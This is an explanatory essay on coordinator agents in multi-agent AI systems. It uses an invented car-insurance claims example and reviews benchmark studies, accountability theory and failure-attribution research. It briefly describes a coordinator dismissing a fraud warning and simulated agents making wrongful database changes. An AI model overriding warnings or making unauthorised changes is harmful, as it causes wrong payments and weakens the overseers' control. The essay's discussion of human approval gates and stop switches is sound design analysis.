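# Central Coordinator Agents in Multi-Agent AI Systems: Accountability, Coupling and Bottlenecks

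## What a coordinator agent does and what it costs

A multi-agent AI system is a group of software agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge, usually because they work on parts of the same task. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query or a web search, and observes the result. Many such systems put one agent in charge. This coordinator, often called an "orchestrator" in the technical literature, divides the task, assigns the parts, checks and combines the results, and decides when to stop. The agents that carry out the parts are called workers or subagents.

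A central coordinator gives a manager one place to check on a job and step in. It also makes every worker depend on that one agent, so its mistakes and delays affect them all.

Systems designed this way were still uncommon in business in mid-2026. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted people at insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. Organisations had several agents but were not deliberately connecting them. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Some customer-facing systems had a router agent that passed a query to a specialist agent, though often only one agent was active at a time. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, so they give a rough picture and no percentages.

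### One insurance claim

Suppose an insurer builds a coordinated system for car claims. The insurer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agents act. A customer reports a damaged door and uploads photographs and a garage's estimate. The coordinator reads the claim, splits it into four subtasks and assigns each to a worker. The subtasks are to confirm that the policy covers the incident, check the documents for inconsistencies, price the repair, and look for signs of fraud.

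Each assignment is a handoff, in which one agent passes a task or result to another. Reid and colleagues favour fixed fields over free text because software can check whether any fields are empty. A handoff about a claim, for example, would have fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. In their example of a free-text handoff, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so a contractor ends up with a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

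Each of the four workers takes 120 seconds to finish its subtask. They run at the same time, so the coordinator receives all four reports after 120 seconds. It then takes 10 seconds to check each result against the assignment and combine it with the others, so it has a recommendation at 160 seconds. The figures here are invented and leave out the time for reading and splitting the claim. One agent working through the four subtasks in turn at the same pace would take 480 seconds. A careful human review takes 180 seconds, which is longer than the agents' whole run. The run leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs.

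The coordinator's job gets harder when reports conflict. Suppose the garage dated its estimate two days before the accident. The fraud worker flags this, but the pricing worker has accepted the estimate. What happens next depends on the coordinator's settings. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists these for any coordinator: how it combines the workers' outputs, whether it may override them, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what ends the run. Majority voting, one of the paper's examples of how to combine outputs, would be useless here because the four workers have answered different questions. The power to override is the most worrying setting, because a coordinator that has it can dismiss the fraud warning after ten seconds' attention, and the insurer then pays the claim.

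The coordinator takes 40 seconds per claim, which makes it a candidate for the system's bottleneck, the component whose capacity limits the output of the whole. The system's dependence on the coordinator's judgement is harder to measure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier study by the same group (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), points out that workers generally cannot see the full task, so a poor split or a poor choice of specialist affects everything downstream. If the coordinator never assigns the fraud check, no worker is in a position to notice the omission. Kim and colleagues also write of a "coordination tax", because agents lose detail when they compress what they know into messages. For example, a coordinator that passes on "door damage" has left out the bent hinge in the third photograph.

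Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, that a central coordinator may become a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. Its checks are also probably less useful than they look if the coordinator runs on the same model as the workers. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with a common base model or prompt share blind spots. If so, the ten-second check will tend to miss the errors that workers tend to make. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for a shared reason.

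### Four topologies

A hub with workers around it is one of several topologies, or patterns of who may send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues define four for multi-agent systems. The table shows the number of two-way links in each, and the number of messages sent when four workers do one round of work on a claim.

| Topology | Who exchanges messages | Links for n workers | Links, n = 4 | Links, n = 12 | Messages per round, n = 4 |
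|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker sends its output to an aggregator | n | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Centralised | The coordinator and each worker | n | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Decentralised | Every worker and every other worker | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 66 | 12 |
| Hybrid | The coordinator and each worker, plus some pairs of workers (here one pair) | n + number of pairs | 5 | 13 | 10 |

An all-to-all network of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links. Each agent links to n − 1 others, and the total is halved because n(n − 1) counts every link twice. With 3 agents, a hub and an all-to-all network both have 3 links. With 40 agents, the hub has 40 links and the all-to-all network has 780.

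In Kim and colleagues' independent topology, the aggregator joins the outputs together without comparing them, so the garage's odd date would go into the file beside the price. In the decentralised topology, agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus. The hybrid topology keeps the coordinator but lets some workers talk directly, so the fraud worker could ask the pricing worker about the estimate without going through the coordinator.

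Link counts are a poor guide to communication overhead, though. The 12 messages in the decentralised row assume that each agent writes separately to each of the others. If every agent instead posts one contribution per round for all to read, debate needs no more messages than a hub does, but each agent has to read n − 1 contributions. Kim and colleagues measured message overhead, relative to a single agent, at 263% for decentralised systems, close to the 285% for centralised ones, and at 515% for hybrids. A hub does concentrate the load on one agent, because all n of its links end there.

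These patterns are older than language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a 1970s system that was also a "general framework for coordinating independent processes". Hayes-Roth and Lesser describe its fifteen modules, each with its own knowledge of sounds, words or grammar, and the blackboard, a global database that held the state of the work. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traces the designs that grew out of such systems. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) does without global control and global data storage, partly to avoid bottlenecks. Any node can manage one task while working as a contractor on another. In master-worker computing, the simplest ancestor, one master process hands out pieces of a computation to interchangeable workers and collects the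 answers. Among the language-model systems that Qi and colleagues survey, HuggingGPT breaks a request into stages, AutoGen can have a commander agent deal with the user while subordinates see only what it passes on, and MetaGPT has product-manager, architect and engineer agents exchange requirement documents and designs. The new element is that a language model now does the dividing and judging that programmers used to write rules for.

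### Four functions that usually travel together

The older systems show that a coordinator combines four roles. It normally makes the decisions, passes on information, keeps the record, and has the authority to approve or stop work. Designers give it all four because everything goes through it anyway, but each role can be centralized or distributed independently of the others.

| Function | Centralised in the claims system | Distributed in the claims system |
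|---|---|---|
| Making decisions | The coordinator chooses a worker for each subtask and accepts or rejects the result | Workers claim subtasks and settle conflicts among themselves |
| Passing information | Every message goes through the coordinator | Workers write to one another directly |
| Keeping the record | One log holds every message, tool call and output | Each agent keeps its own history |
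| Holding authority to approve or stop | One claims manager approves payments and can halt the system | Each claims handler can approve or halt the claims on their own desk |

Kim and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what agents do. Confusing the two has caused problems before. In a design note, STScI (2012), the institute that runs science operations for the Hubble Space Telescope, described a data-processing system whose controller had to know where to send every message. If one recipient failed, control of the entire system became ambiguous, and keeping and recovering control affected throughput as much as the volume of observations did. STScI considered replacing this design with a blackboard, a shared store that processes read from and write to. The controller would no longer need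 to carry their messages, so control could survive the loss of a recipient.

Record-keeping is the coordinator function that designers most easily take for granted. A centralised topology does not by itself produce a central record. The coordinator sees the fraud worker's report, but the searches behind it may exist only in the worker's own history. Reid and colleagues list this scattering of context and reasoning across agents as a risk factor in its own right. A system can also have a central record without a coordinator, if every agent writes to the same log.

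The harness, the ordinary software that runs an agent's loop, can hold an action until a person approves it, so authority need not belong to an agent. The insurer could have its payment system refuse any transfer that lacks a handler's approval, whichever agent recommended it. It could also give the duty manager a stop switch that cuts off the workers' tools directly, since a switch that relies on the coordinator to stop the workers would fail whenever the coordinator did.

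### Accountability needs someone who can lose something

A coordinator gives people one agent to question, but accountability requires more than that. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. No sanction has to follow, but Bovens insists that without the possibility of one there is only "non-committal provision of information". Transparency is also insufficient, because open records do not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise them. On this definition, a complete trace of a claim can support accountability but does not establish it.

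An AI coordinator can carry out the early steps of accountability by producing the trace, stating reasons for paying the claim, and answering a manager's questions. The manager can judge the answers but has no penalty to impose, since the coordinator has no salary, licence or career to lose. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them.

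Bovens says that accountability is about prevention and anticipation, but a coordinator that starts afresh with each claim retains nothing from earlier reprimands that could lead it to avoid another. His definition, read literally, might still cover the coordinator, because he counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences, and the insurer can overturn the coordinator's decision, withdraw its permissions or switch it off. But overturning a decision corrects only one claim, and retraining the coordinator is maintenance. Neither has consequences for whoever chose to let it settle claims unsupervised.

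So the actor has to be a person or an organisation. Reid and colleagues want a named party to answer for what each agent does, the process it runs and the limits placed on it. At the insurer that might be the head of claims, with the board, the regulator and the courts as forums. To explain a wrong payment, the head of claims needs attribution, which means establishing which agent and step caused the payment and which principal authorised it. They also need a legible system, whose records and layout let a person understand what is happening in time to stop the payment.

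### Tight coupling

The time available to act depends on slack. In a tightly coupled system, parts depend on each other with so little slack that trouble in one quickly reaches the others. The sociologist Charles Perrow made coupling one of the two dimensions of his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The other is complexity, the degree to which small failures can combine in unforeseen ways. His encyclopaedia article on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the marks of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers put them, whereas in a loosely coupled system they are often available by chance. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one component brings down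 others, while a university is loosely coupled because another teacher can stand in and the dean can retract a bad decision.

Smith also calls his network "loosely coupled", but he means that its nodes spend most of their time computing rather than communicating. This is different from being independent, because two agents may exchange only one message an hour and still be unable to continue without it.

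The claims system has both loose and tight coupling by Perrow's list. The workers are loosely coupled to one another: their subtasks can run in any order, and if the fraud worker crashes, another can repeat the check with a delay of 120 seconds. All four workers are tightly coupled to the coordinator, which must split the claim before any of them can start and combine their reports before the claim can be finished. If the coordinator holds the state of the claim only in its context window, the limited stretch of text a model works from, no substitute can take over halfway.

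Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some complex, tightly coupled systems with catastrophic potential. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find him too pessimistic, because a simpler and more loosely coupled design can often provide the same basic function. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits handoffs between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow himself says that separation rules loosened that system, so they disagree mostly about how many systems can be loosened this way. An insurer can tolerate more delay than an air traffic controller, since a claim for a car door can wait an hour without much harm, provided the finished reports are stored outside the coordinator.

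## Deciding whether the task needs a coordinator

A coordinator adds 40 seconds to each of the insurer's claims and makes four workers depend on one agent. The simplest alternative is to have one agent do everything. Kim and colleagues compared this with their four topologies. On average, the single agent did about as well as a team with a coordinator, but the results varied widely by task. A coordinator nearly doubled the success rate on financial research and halved it on a planning game.

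### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues ran all five architectures on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, so they tested 260 of the 270 possible configurations. Each team had three workers, and every system had the same tools and task instructions. They also matched budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial (tokens are the word fragments models read and write).

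| Architecture | Success rate | Reasoning turns | Overhead | Success per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | 0% | 67.7 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 58% | 42.4 |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 263% | 23.9 |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 27.7 | 285% | 21.5 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 515% | 13.6 |

Overhead is the number of extra turns as a share of the single agent's turns. For a centralised system, this is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%. Only the ratios in the last column mean much, since no agent solves 67 tasks with 1,000 tokens. A centralised system solved about a third as many tasks per token as a single agent.

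That column is also a reason to doubt that token use was matched. The single and centralised systems had almost the same success rate, so with equal token use they would have had almost the same success per token. The step limits also differed. A single agent could take 10 steps, while three workers taking 3 steps in each of 5 rounds could take 45. The teams probably had more resources, yet the centralised system's success rate was only about the same as the single agent's.

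The table's figures for single and centralised systems also slightly favour the coordinator, because they are means of only the first four benchmarks. Including the other two, on programming and command-line work, gives means of 0.455 for single agents and 0.44 for centralised teams.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

The results differ far more between tasks than between architectures. The table shows relative changes, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise of 28 percentage points.

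| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised | Change | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% | Centralised, +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 0.318 | 0.319 | +0.2% | Decentralised, +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% | Decentralised, +5.6% |
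| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration by typed command | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

The traces suggest why. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall, all in three turns. For the same task, a coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three workers had nothing useful to do but still used tokens on messages.

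A single agent answering a finance question about a merger searched the news, then company filings, and then spent turns three to seven on one source after another without covering enough of the topic. With a coordinator, one worker handled regulation and news, another handled the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

The contrast seems to arise because a finance question splits into parts that agents can work on separately, while each crafting step depends on the one before. Difficulty does not explain it. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and finance (0.407) and crafting (0.419) were nearly equal. The score would be a poor predictor anyway, because they based it partly on how badly teams had performed.

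A car claim looks more like the finance questions, because the price of a new door does not depend on whether the policy covers it. But the finance workers each had a large body of material to search. If checking coverage takes a single database query, a worker assigned to it is not much more useful than the agent that checked the Minecraft inventory.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops paying once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The number comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. With the variables expressed in standard deviations from their means, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

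0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent success)

and reaches zero when single-agent success is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the mean. That corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The 0.040 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and putting those endpoints into the formula gives thresholds of 0.31 standard deviations below the mean and 0.66 above it. The 0.236 is also uncertain. It is statistically significant if the 260 results are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the fact that they come from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

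Kim and colleagues still call the rule their most robust finding, because single-agent success was the only variable that remained significant under both of their statistical corrections. This means that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for every architecture, which is little help in deciding whether to add a coordinator. As Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, the regression explains how well a system performs, not how much it gains over a single agent.

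In a separate check on the programming and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would do better or worse than the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each result rests on only 20 tasks, though, with a confidence interval of about 20 points either way. The decision to use a coordinator depends on the centralised team's results alone. That team did worse than the single agent in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more. In the nine cases below 45%, it did better in five, the same in two and worse in two. A high single-agent score is therefore a good reason to leave out the coordinator, but a low score is weak grounds for adding one.

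There is little reason to expect one threshold to fit all tasks. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) models rounds of discussion in which a wrong agent becomes right with probability a and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. A round raises average accuracy only while accuracy is below a / (a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, it helps only while accuracy is below 75%. If it spoils 30% of right answers instead, that limit falls to 50%. The model assumes that neither probability depends on how many other agents are right, which is probably too simple, but an insurer could estimate both from its own traces.

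### Team size

Larger teams talk more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for the total number of turns T taken by n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is above 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. A team of five, such as a coordinator and four workers, would take about 51 turns, compared with the 7.2 measured for a single agent. A team of ten would take about 157. The study concludes that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents.

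The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the curve rests on averages for teams of at most four agents. The pattern of communication also matters a great deal, since three independent workers took 11.4 turns while three debating ones took 26.1. In tests with one to nine agents, the weaker of two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five.

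When teams mixed strong and weak models on the web-browsing benchmark, strong workers under a weak coordinator beat weak workers under a strong one by 2 to 5 points in all three model families. All the mixed centralised teams did worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. An insurer that can afford the better model for only part of the system should probably give it to the workers, though this evidence comes from only one benchmark.

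### The 17.2-fold error figure

Readers will probably first hear of this study through its finding that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures cannot be multiples of the task failure rate, because a single agent failed on 53% of the tasks, and 17.2 times 53% is more than 900%.

Kim and colleagues estimated the factors from the tokens in execution traces, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They report that the share of tasks that fail is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Based on the success rates in the first table, the ratio is 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent teams and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 for centralised ones, so a team with a coordinator failed about as often as one agent alone.

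In the regression, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance, either by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332), though it did interact with single-agent success (p = 0.022). These results only weakly support the common claim that a coordinator is a safety feature. There is better but narrower evidence that coordinators reduced the rate at which agents forgot relevant context, to 8.3% compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

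### Better coordination or more information

A team of agents may outperform a single agent only because it read more text. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, raise this objection to most published comparisons. They take it from Ao and colleagues, who proved that if two systems differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length as well as in architecture, nobody can tell from the results which difference mattered.

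This objection applies to the finance result. All the systems had the same search tools, but three workers had more chances to use them than one agent limited to ten steps. Some of the 80.8% may come from extra searching, and a single agent with a higher step limit might have achieved that part too.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five arrangements, including a planner with specialists, on 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All the questions resolved after the model's training data ended. Every agent had the same tools, with web search switched off. No difference in performance between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The planner with specialists used about 3.2 times as many tokens as three independent agents. However, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated that they needed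 about 350 questions per arrangement to detect a difference of the size they had in mind, so their results do not show that the arrangements are equally good.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a condition for when messages between agents can add information at all. Let Y be the correct answer, S what every agent can see, and X₁ to Xₖ the evidence that only one agent has. If

I(Y; X₁, …, Xₖ | S) = 0

the private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what the shared material already does. No exchange of messages can then add information about the answer, because agents can only write messages from the evidence they have, and processing evidence cannot put new information into it.

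The claims system meets this condition if every worker can open the whole file. Dividing the work might still help, since a model rarely gets everything out of a file in one reading and more computation on the same material can improve its answer. But a single agent can also do that extra computation. The condition no longer holds if, for example, only the fraud worker may query an industry database of past claims, because its report then contains information that isn't in the file.

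Even splitting the evidence between agents does not guarantee a better result. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did this with debating agents, they scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Extra computation accounts for many of the published gains from using teams of agents. The same paper reworks results by Choi and colleagues for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time and a debate between five agents 71.5%. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, given before any of them had read the others, did better than the debate, at 74.7%. Across the nine studies in the paper's audit, there were 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single run and a repeated-sampling baseline was also available. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over that baseline.

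A coordinated system should therefore have to outperform the same model run several times on the same budget. If a coordinator triples the cost of assessing a claim, the fair comparison is with a single agent that assesses the claim three times and takes the majority decision.

### Tests with newer models

The models in the main study date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Kim and colleagues did a small follow-up on web browsing with three later models. Adding a coordinator raised the success rate from 0.45 to 0.48 for GPT-5.2, from 0.36 to 0.44 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.34 to 0.48 for Gemini 3 Flash. This supports using a coordinator, but the follow-up is also evidence against the regression, which predicted that the hybrid topology would be best for all three models when it was best for none. The paper's headline figure of 87% correct architecture choices comes from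 held-out results on benchmarks the regression already covered.

Yang and Shi ran the test closest to an insurance desk. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, their agents dealt with customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, under a written policy and with access to company records. In the team version, a coordinator planned and talked to the customer, one worker read and changed the database, and another gave advice on the policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that met the technical checks, and tied in the other. The single agent scored clearly below 45% in two combinations, so the rule favoured a team there, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

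The team made 43 wrongful database changes in 1,950 conversations and the single agent made 55, which is too small a difference to count as an effect. This result gives an insurer little reason to expect that a second agent will stop wrong payments. Most of the team's shortfall against the single agent came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens before finishing. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in three combinations, the team tied twice and lost once while using 2.6 to 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

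However, their coordinator could not see the definitions of the database tools, and the worker carried out only 25% of its change orders exactly as written. A fix raised this to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment. I would not generalize its result to all coordinators.

The warning is still fair because dividing work among specialists often leaves the planner without what the specialists know. Planning and checking alone did not cause the problem. A single agent that planned each step and reviewed its own draft did about as well as the ordinary single agent on three combinations, and it beat the team on two.

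Other comparisons mostly point the same way:

- *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) pairs a planner with an executor on business software. The pair had a modest advantage with weaker models, but the single agent remained competitive and cost less.
- Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both designs the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked inferences. The single agent generally did as well or better. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, which could happen with a thick claims file.
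- *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) has the newest models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, one agent and a team arrived at equally cheap plans for five of eight electricity systems, and the team's plans cost slightly more for the other three.

### Letting ordinary code coordinate

A designer can divide the work without putting an agent in charge of it. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that automatically design or direct their own teams. These systems mostly did worse than one agent that answered five times and took the majority answer, and they cost up to ten times as much.

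The same researchers then built a workflow by hand for an artificial finance task, in which the solver must work out from price tables which investor reaches a profit target first or last. One model call turns the question into a structured form. Python code then starts the extraction and calculation agents for each investor, processing the investors in parallel, and compares the final dates. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 57.0% for the five-answer vote to 96.5%, at a similar cost. The best automatic system added 6 points. The workflow helped a weaker open model less (from 26.1% to 36.1%) and did not help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes.

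Jwalapuram and colleagues designed both the task and the workflow, so 96.5% is what a team can achieve when it knows exactly how the work is structured. Insurers often know their claims work nearly that well because they write the procedures themselves.

### Choosing a design for the claims system

The insurer can try four designs in order, and stop at the first that is good enough.

1. Start with one agent that has all the tools and the whole file. It takes 480 seconds for a damaged door, and few customers will mind waiting eight minutes.
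2. If one agent is too slow or loses track of the file, and every claim needs the same checks, use a fixed workflow. Code starts all four checks at once and has the reports after 120 seconds. A simple rule compares the date of the garage's estimate with the date of the accident and sends any conflict to a claims handler, so no agent has the power to dismiss the fraud warning.
3. Add a coordinator if the list of subtasks depends on the case and the parts can proceed separately. A motorway collision might involve nine vehicles, two injured passengers and a foreign lorry, and nobody can write the list of checks for that in advance.
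4. Consider peers if the agents hold information that they may not pool, or need one another's findings while they work. Two insurers disputing liability for a collision would each want to keep their own records and their own agent.

The success rates above don't measure speed, which is a legitimate reason to go beyond the first design. Speed is a weaker reason to go beyond the second, the fixed workflow, because it is 40 seconds faster than the coordinator.

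The insurer should test the choice on past claims whose correct outcome it knows. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a suitable design for rule-bound casework. The researchers choose the coordinated system for the main comparison before they look at any results. They then tune a single agent until its token use per case is within 10% of the coordinated system's, and run both on 40 cases, five times each. The insurer would also have to give both systems the same databases, or it could not tell whether better coordination or better information caused a difference in results.

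Forty claims would be too few to distinguish between systems with similar success rates. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 cases and about 5 with 400. The insurer should also count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately, since a system can reduce one by increasing the other.

Door claims alone would probably never justify a coordinator, but a mixed caseload might, because some agent or person has to notice unusual claims and decide what extra checks they need. Suppose the coordinator does better in the insurer's trial on its full range of claims, and the insurer adopts it for that reason.

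## Establishing what caused an outcome and who answers for it

Suppose the documents worker misses the date on the garage's estimate. The fraud worker warns about it, but the coordinator dismisses the warning and approves the claim. Weeks later, the insurer discovers that the door was damaged before the reported accident, so it has wrongly paid €1,840.

A coordinator gives the insurer a place to start looking, since everything goes through one agent, but it may not make responsibility as clear as people often argue. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution (which agent and step) from principal attribution (who authorised the action), and the insurer could establish only one of these. For example, it could prove that the coordinator approved the payment without being able to find out who allowed the coordinator to overrule fraud warnings.

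Reid and colleagues describe three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve. Experiments support this for incomplete records, but people and models often fail to find the decisive step even in a complete record.

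### Incomplete records

Most research on this problem uses a dataset called Who&When. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025) built it from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. The logs contain what each agent wrote but omit much of what it received.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures from the outputs alone. They then collected 220 new failures with complete records and had an agent search each record for the cause. With everything available, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. These figures fell to 56% and 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 54% and 17% when the background information on prompts, tools and system design was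 also removed.

Logs need to include inputs because the same output can result from a worker's mistake or from correctly following a bad instruction. If the log shows only that the pricing worker accepted €1,840, nobody can tell whether the coordinator sent it the garage's estimate or just the figure.

Chen and colleagues' results also give little support to the idea that a coordinator makes causes easier to find. Their agent scored 67.0% for identifying the agent at fault and 30.8% for identifying the step on Magentic-One, a fixed team under an orchestrator. Its scores were almost the same on Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task (67.1% and 30.6%), and slightly lower on SWE-Agent, a single agent with tools (63.6% and 29.6%). The comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage because each system had only 44 to 91 failures and SWE-Agent had different tasks.

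### Finding the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ′. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. Three experts used their judgement to apply the definition. They spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

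The researchers then tested three ways of having a language model, mainly GPT-4o, do the same job:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

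All-at-once was best at naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and step-by-step was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so the best results were well above chance for the agent but only slightly above it for the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

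Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o, so its gains come mostly from the method. The method works backwards from the wrong answer through the steps that supplied its information, looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and picks up to four candidate errors. The model then assesses whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

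*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses handoffs and repeated details, such as an unusual number, to select the steps that contributed to the final result. A model then reads those steps closely, along with an outline of the rest of the run.

| Failures | Correct answer given to the model? | Agent, 2025 | Agent, 2026 | Step, 2025 | Step, 2026 | 2026 source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 184 | Yes | 54.6% | 69.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% | Luo and colleagues |
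| 126 short logs | No | 51.1% | 66.7% | 16.6% | 50.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| 58 long logs | No | 53.4% | 74.1% | 8.8% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |

The 2025 columns show the best result from the three original methods, with the first row weighted by the number of logs. The short logs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 52. In the first row, the 2026 agent figure comes from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the step figure from GLM-5.3-Flash.

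Newer models also do better without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several of them using prompting alone, though stronger models are already available. On the 28 logs in the long-log part of Who&When, Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 23 (82.1%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way), and Opus 4.8 identified the right step in 11 (39.3%).

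One result is much better than all of these, but it comes from a benchmark whose makers planted the errors deliberately. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activations. It found the right step in 91.4% of cases on this newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other failures from the same benchmark. When trained on a separate dataset, the same method scored 45.4% on the short logs of Who&When and 33.3% on the long ones. An insurer that trains a tool on planted errors should therefore expect it to do worse on real ones.

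The cause of a failure is still hard to find in long runs. Luo and colleagues tested 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. They found the exact step that caused the failure in at most 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%. A door claim probably resembles the short logs, while the nine-vehicle motorway collision probably resembles the long ones.

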